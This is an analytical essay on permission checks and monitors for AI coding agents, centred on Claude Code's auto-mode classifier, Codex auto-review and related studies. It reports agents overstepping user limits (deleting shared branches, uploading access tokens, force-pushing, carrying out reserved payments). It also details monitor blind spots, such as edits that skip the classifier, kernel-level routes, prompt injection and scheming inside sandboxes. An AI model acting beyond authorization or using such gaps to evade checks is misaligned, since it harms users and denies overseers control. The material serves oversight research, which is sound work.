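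In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with newer models in a setting closer to monitoring. They wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserves certain actions, for example by asking for a batch of payments to be prepared but not issued. A single agent carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% when supervisor agents divided the work and passed instructions down to other agents.

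GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the user's limits in 45% of its multi-agent runs, mostly when the lead agent first restated the task. This rarely caused harm when Sol also carried out the work, because the agents doing the work still didn't take reserved actions. When Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work under supervisors, reserved actions went ahead in 25% of tasks, compared with 1% when Sol filled every role in the same arrangement. The limits were lost or weakened about as often in both cases, so testing Sol only with other Sol agents would have hidden the problem.

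Xu and colleagues then compared two remedies that both turned the user's request into a set of structured rules. In one, the rules passed from agent to agent, and each agent could tighten but never loosen them. This stopped every reserved action, but the agents tightened the rules so much that they blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required. In the other, a separate component kept the original rules outside the chain and checked every action against them. This reduced reserved actions with every combination of models but didn't eliminate them, and it blocked at most 3.5% of required calls.

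The second remedy, checking against the user's request, added only 7–19% to the text the system processed because the request is short. It works when the original request states the limits. That request doesn't include approvals given partway through a task, and the experiment had no real ones because the software automatically granted every confirmation the checker asked for. Those later approvals still need a record that shows who gave them and that no summarizer can rewrite.

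## The automatic permission check in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve each action, so a long task could require dozens of approvals. According to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of the requests and paid less attention to them over time. The post describes *auto mode*, in which a language model approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

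Anthropic tuned this check mainly to stop what it calls *overeager* behaviour, in which an agent trying to help goes further than the user wanted. In earlier incidents at Anthropic, Claude deleted branches (separate lines of work on a codebase) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database.

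### How an action reaches the classifier

Suppose a user asks the agent to clean up old branches. The agent starts by searching and reading files. Claude Code allows these tools without a check because they can't change anything. This first tier also includes any commands that match a narrow approval the user set up earlier.

The agent then edits a settings file in the project folder. Claude Code also allows this under the second tier, because developers can review such edits in version control and checking each one would slow down routine coding.

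Finally, the agent issues a command that deletes branches on the shared server. All remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder, go to the third tier, a *transcript classifier*. At launch, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a list of more than twenty types of action to block. It should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and the command can't be undone.

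The classifier works in two stages. In the first, fast stage, the model answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same text again and reasons step by step before deciding. This saves money by skipping the reasoning for most actions, unlike the cascades for chatbot conversations, which put a cheaper detector first.

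When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

Auto mode suspends users' broad standing approvals, since otherwise the classifier would never receive the commands most able to do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing approval for shell commands, and many of these approvals covered almost any command.

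### What each stage catches and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its employees, on real overeager actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and on invented attempts to leak data.

| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
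| Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions. Total recall is the product of the two stages' recalls, so dividing the total by the fast stage's recall gives the reasoning stage's own recall on the overeager actions it receives:

0.83 / 0.934 ≈ 0.89

On the synthetic leaks, the same calculation gives 0.943 / 0.982, or about 96%.

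The reasoning stage misses more overeager actions than the fast stage, accounting for 10.4 of the 17 percentage points missed, compared with 6.6 for the fast stage. A perfect reasoning stage would raise total recall from 83% to 93.4%, while a perfect fast stage would raise it to about 89%, assuming the reasoning stage caught the same share of the extra actions passed to it.

The two stages differ only in their final instruction, and the fast stage's instruction favors blocking, so the extra misses don't mean that reasoning makes the model worse at recognizing danger. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, which is easy to defend. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The fast stage alone would block about 9 of them along with 849 harmless ones, so roughly 1% of its blocks would be correct. Both stages together would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40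 harmless ones, so 17% would be correct. With the fast stage alone, a session would also reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would have to answer prompts again.

All of these figures for overeager actions come from 52 cases. A 17% miss rate means nine missed actions, and the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The reasoning stage's own recall could be from 76% to 96%. (The fast stage's 6.6% corresponds to 3.4 actions, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs.) The synthetic set is much larger, and many of its leaks are disguised, but Anthropic generated them for the test, so the miss rate in real sessions may differ.

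### Recognizing danger and misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to shared code), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history. The classifier labels this as destructive but treats the user's remark as permission. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that one approval to later actions.

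These are errors of judgement, because the classifier read the user's words and they did not authorize the action. Hu's monitors made a similar mistake when they treated a bare claim of authorization as verified. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

This finding rests on only about nine misses, if the ones Anthropic examined were the real overeager actions. The test set is also limited to actions that somebody noticed and objected to. An action whose danger wasn't visible in the command is less likely to be included, so the set probably understates how often the classifier lacks the evidence it needs.

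### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the exact commands and edits. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and tool results, including the contents of files and web pages.

The permission check removes the agent's prose because the agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An overeager agent may sincerely write that the user implicitly approved a deletion, or that a server belongs to the current task. The earlier experiment on AI-generated video clips showed how persuasive such accounts can be.

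Tool results carry a different risk, *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page to redirect the agent. If the classifier never reads the page, the instructions can't influence it directly. It can often still block the resulting action, such as sending a file of passwords to an unknown website, without knowing what prompted it. A separate probe screens the tool results and adds a warning for the agent when they look like an attack.

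But removing tool results also hides where the details of a command came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The agent may have looked up the user's jobs and found exactly one, or it may have picked a colleague's job with a similar name. The classifier's input can be identical in both cases, so it has to either block a legitimate request or risk letting the agent cancel someone else's work. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) proposes a guard that requires evidence for every action from the user's request, the tool's documentation or the session's history, including earlier tool results. Such a guard could distinguish the two cases, but it would need the tool results that Anthropic removes. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback and accepts it because removing them protects against injection.

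Anthropic also tested showing the classifier more text and less text. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse on the overeager actions, probably because longer text is harder to read and gives the agent more room to frame what it did. Showing only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested. Anthropic published no rates for these variants. It also added the messages and the tool results together, so we can't tell which of the two made the classifier worse.

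Removing context creates a problem when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent writes the second agent's instructions, but they appear where the user's messages normally would, so everything in them looks authorized. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. The classifier runs again when the second agent returns its results, but it can then only add a warning.

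### Actions that skip the classifier

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues, who are outside Anthropic, tested auto mode on 128 requests they wrote about running and maintaining software systems. The requests made the user's general aim clear, but not the target, scope or risk. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 93 of them (36.8%) never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder.

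The permission check missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions overall. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and flagged 31.9% of the safe ones. These percentages imply that 142 of the 253 actions were dangerous, since no other whole-number counts fit them.

| What happened to the dangerous action | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the classifier | 51 | 36% |
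| Reached the classifier, which allowed it | 64 | 45% |
| Reached the classifier, which blocked it | 27 | 19% |

Incomplete coverage thus accounts for fewer than half of the misses. A perfect classifier with the same coverage would still have missed 36% of the dangerous actions. If the existing classifier had checked every action, and had done as well on the edits as on the actions it already checked, the miss rate would still have been about 70%.

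The classifier also performed worse on these tasks than its miss rate alone suggests. It blocked 30% of the dangerous actions it received and 32% of the safe ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. With so few actions, the true block rate could be up to about 12 percentage points higher for dangerous actions than for safe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the workload, since they made every request ambiguous on purpose. That explanation is reasonable, but users most need the check when their requests are ambiguous. If a request doesn't make clear what the user authorized, even an ideal classifier can only guess or ask.

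Coverage was worst on tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files and records, where the miss rate was 92.9%. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents instead edited the files that record a system's state. These edits had much the same effect but belonged to a tier that skips the classifier. The agents were looking for another way to finish the task, not trying to evade the classifier.

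The second tier is safest when an edit has no effect until somebody runs the code. If the agent writes a harmful script and then runs it, the command goes to the classifier, which can read the script in the earlier tool call. An edit to a state file may take effect without a later command for the classifier to check. Some fixed rules narrow this gap. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that auto mode never automatically approves writes to a set of protected locations, and that no mode automatically approves deleting certain critical folders.

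OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable check that reviews a much smaller share of actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one snapshot of OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. A reviewing model checked the other 720, which needed to go beyond those limits, and refused seven.

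The 7% coverage can't be compared directly with the 63% in the test of Claude Code, because the two figures measure different things. In Codex, a sandbox limits what an unreviewed action can do. The second tier of auto mode relies instead on the type of action, on the assumption that an edit inside the project does little harm. The risk depends on how much damage the skipped actions can cause, and a sandbox limits that more firmly. But an agent can still ruin the files it has permission to change, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a scheming model could act inside the sandbox without the reviewer ever receiving those actions.

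A system that checks every tool call may still miss some of what an agent does, because one approved call can set off other actions. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, identified 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect, five of which bypass every kind of check except one in the kernel, the core of the operating system. They then ran a fixed set of 15 actions on real agent software and used a recorder in the kernel to establish what happened. A permission check combined with a gateway, which inspects traffic to outside tools, evaluated all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, such as direct file writes and network connections.

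A security program in the kernel evaluated seven of those eight actions and no tool calls. Running both would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. However, the kernel program receives only details such as file paths and network addresses, so it can't compare an action with what the user asked for. These counts come from a small test set that covers four of the 15 routes, and they don't show how much of an agent's ordinary activity goes unchecked.

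### Comparing the classifier with human reviewers

Auto mode began as a research preview for business teams, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, the company made it the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic tested its own product to support this decision, though outside firms did some of the work.

For the main experiment, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

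The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall rate, so some commands seem to have been hard for both to catch.

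This is strong evidence against the common habit of clicking through requests. Real users were approving 97% of them by then. It is weaker evidence against careful review, because the testers were not working on their own code and may have been less alert than a developer whose own database was at risk. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment, and recall alone doesn't show which reviewer is better. The classifier's earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4% makes it unlikely that it did better just by blocking a lot, but that rate came from other data and an earlier version.

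Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions as containing a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The auto mode share could be lower just because the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in that mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

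A third comparison provides little evidence about how much auto mode helps. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of what an approval check can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review, although that mode also restores the sandbox. OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

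### Adding facts about the workspace

The August version of the classifier receives more information than the March version. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the classifier receives the code repository's current status, which shows what would be lost. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The same upload command can be routine or a serious leak depending on the destination, and the command alone may not be enough to tell which.

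These additions came partly from a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment it protects. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

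Some of the attacks stayed hidden from Anthropic. On these, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. If the old miss rate was also 12% here, the new one would be

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 0.078

or about 8%. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to attacks that Anthropic had studied. But the changes included new rules about sharing data as well as new facts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the facts. Anthropic also gave no false-alarm rate for the new version, which leaves open whether it separates dangerous actions from safe ones better or only blocks more.

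Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists what information to give a monitor as one of the main questions the exercise raised. A monitor needs the important details to decide well, but giving it more text increases the risk of prompt injection, raises costs, adds delay and worsens performance because the input is longer. Repository status is a good candidate for inclusion because it is short, bears directly on the decision, and comes from ordinary software rather than from the agent's account of its work.

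Some relevant facts have to come from the user. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier by default trusts only the current folder and the repository's configured remote servers. It may therefore block an upload to another server owned by the user's company until someone lists that server as trusted. Even a more capable model couldn't tell from the command that the company owns the server.

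### Running the command before judging it

The consequences of a command can also depend on code that the classifier never reads. Developers often run `make clean` to delete temporary files, but a file in each project defines what the command does, and in some projects it may delete source code as well.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before deciding whether to allow it. Caper records what the command changed, which sensitive files it read and which network connections it attempted. A language model then reads a short report of these effects and allows or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the workspace and tells the agent why.

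The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a *safe twin* with the same request and command but a tool that really was harmless. They gave the same approving model different inputs and compared the results.

| What the model reads | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
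| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Adding the dialogue reduced harm but made the model block more of the safe twins, which Wu and colleagues describe as a trade-off between the two errors. But harm fell by more than false blocks rose, so the dialogue may have contained some real evidence, such as code that the agent had already printed. Asking a model to predict the effects made it more cautious but did not help it recognize the safe twins. Showing it the observed effects was the only change that reduced both kinds of error.

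Once the model had the observed effects, adding the full dialogue seems to have made it slightly worse, with eight harmful outcomes instead of one. This fits Anthropic's experience that extra text can distract a classifier. A monitor may still need the user's messages, because users sometimes ask for a deletion in ordinary work, whereas deleting a protected file was always wrong in these tasks.

Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode inside Claude Code, first with its own classifier and then with Caper in its place. With Caper, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden harm, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on 682 more varied tasks. Both the classifier and Caper used an OpenAI model in this test, and the agent was a Chinese model, so the figures don't measure the product Anthropic sells. They do show how much a better front end can reduce harm with the same judge. The smaller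 gain on the varied tasks suggests that hidden effects were only part of the difficulty there.

The reports are short, with a median length of 0.9 kilobytes compared with 62.5 for the full record of system activity. Running the command first has drawbacks. The system has to disable or simulate the network, because a message can't be taken back once it has left the computer. A program may also behave differently when it runs again. Caper checks only shell commands, so it would not close the gap that Ji and colleagues found for file edits.

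### When the agent's reasoning helps

Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's prose seems to conflict with research from OpenAI. Current models usually write out a *chain of thought*, which is their reasoning before they act or answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, found that monitors that read this reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that received only actions and final answers, and gained more from extra computing time. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same advantage with models of a different design. The advantage arose partly because some of these models' final answers contained little or no explanation, so a monitor without the reasoning had little evidence.

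OpenAI's monitors had a different task, however. In many of the evaluations, they had to determine why a model had behaved as it did, for example whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it meant to cheat on a test. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and their reasoning may be the only way to tell them apart. A permission check instead has to determine whether the user authorized an action. An agent's good intentions don't authorize it to delete a shared branch, and its belief that the user would approve isn't evidence that the user did.

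What a monitor can catch also depends on the kind of text it reads. The messages in a coding session are written for a reader and may present the agent's choices favorably, whereas a chain of thought is working material. OpenAI tested a similar distinction by asking models follow-up questions about their behaviour. Monitors improved less when they read only the models' answers than when they also read the reasoning behind those answers. However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that reasoning can be unreliable too, because it can leave out what influenced a decision or justify the decision afterwards.

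Even for permission checks, the effect of the agent's stated reasoning varies between models. *ToolRosetta* (2026) removed this reasoning from the input of several guards that check tool calls. On a set of prompt injection attacks, Claude's false-alarm rate fell by 3.2 percentage points and its recall didn't change, because the agent's reasoning had repeated the attackers' instructions. The false-alarm rates of three other guards rose by 3.6 to 11.9 points. On a set of malicious requests, removing the reasoning lowered Gemini's recall by 4.4 points when the user's request was also missing, but not when the request was available. This suggests that the reasoning had mainly served as a substitute for the request.

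Extra input can't hurt an ideal judge, but *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) notes that practical monitors of reasoning work with imperfect approximations. Extra input can distract these monitors and give attackers openings, so each addition has to be useful enough to justify those risks.

OpenAI's permission check for Codex gives its reviewer nearly everything that Anthropic removes. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the hidden chain of thought. It can also inspect files itself to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. The reviewer could therefore in principle establish where "job abc123" came from, but it also reads tool results that could contain planted instructions.

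Trębacz and colleagues report that this reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. A reviewer that sees tool results can evidently still catch injections, although their testers found ways to mislead it. The 90.3% can't be compared with Anthropic's 83%, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real, and nobody has run both companies' checks on the same overeager actions.

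*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reported that OpenAI's code review model, which looks for mistakes in proposed changes, did significantly better with access to the whole repository than with the change alone. Whether a change breaks something often depends on code elsewhere, much as the effect of `make clean` depends on a makefile that the command doesn't show.

Companies can divide information among several monitors. Anthropic regards its permission check and the monitoring of reasoning as complementary. The check can block a harmful command even when the model conceals its intentions, while a monitor of reasoning may notice a harmful plan whose individual steps look harmless. Keeping the reasoning readable takes effort, however, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that this effort is justified only while access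 to reasoning materially improves on watching actions alone. It also argues that developers should disclose any shrinking of that advantage.

Safe twins like those of Wu and colleagues are a practical way to measure such differences for any input. If adding an input makes a monitor block more of the dangerous versions and no more of the twins, the input has supplied useful evidence. If blocks rise equally in both groups, the monitor has only become stricter, which the operator could have achieved by changing a threshold.
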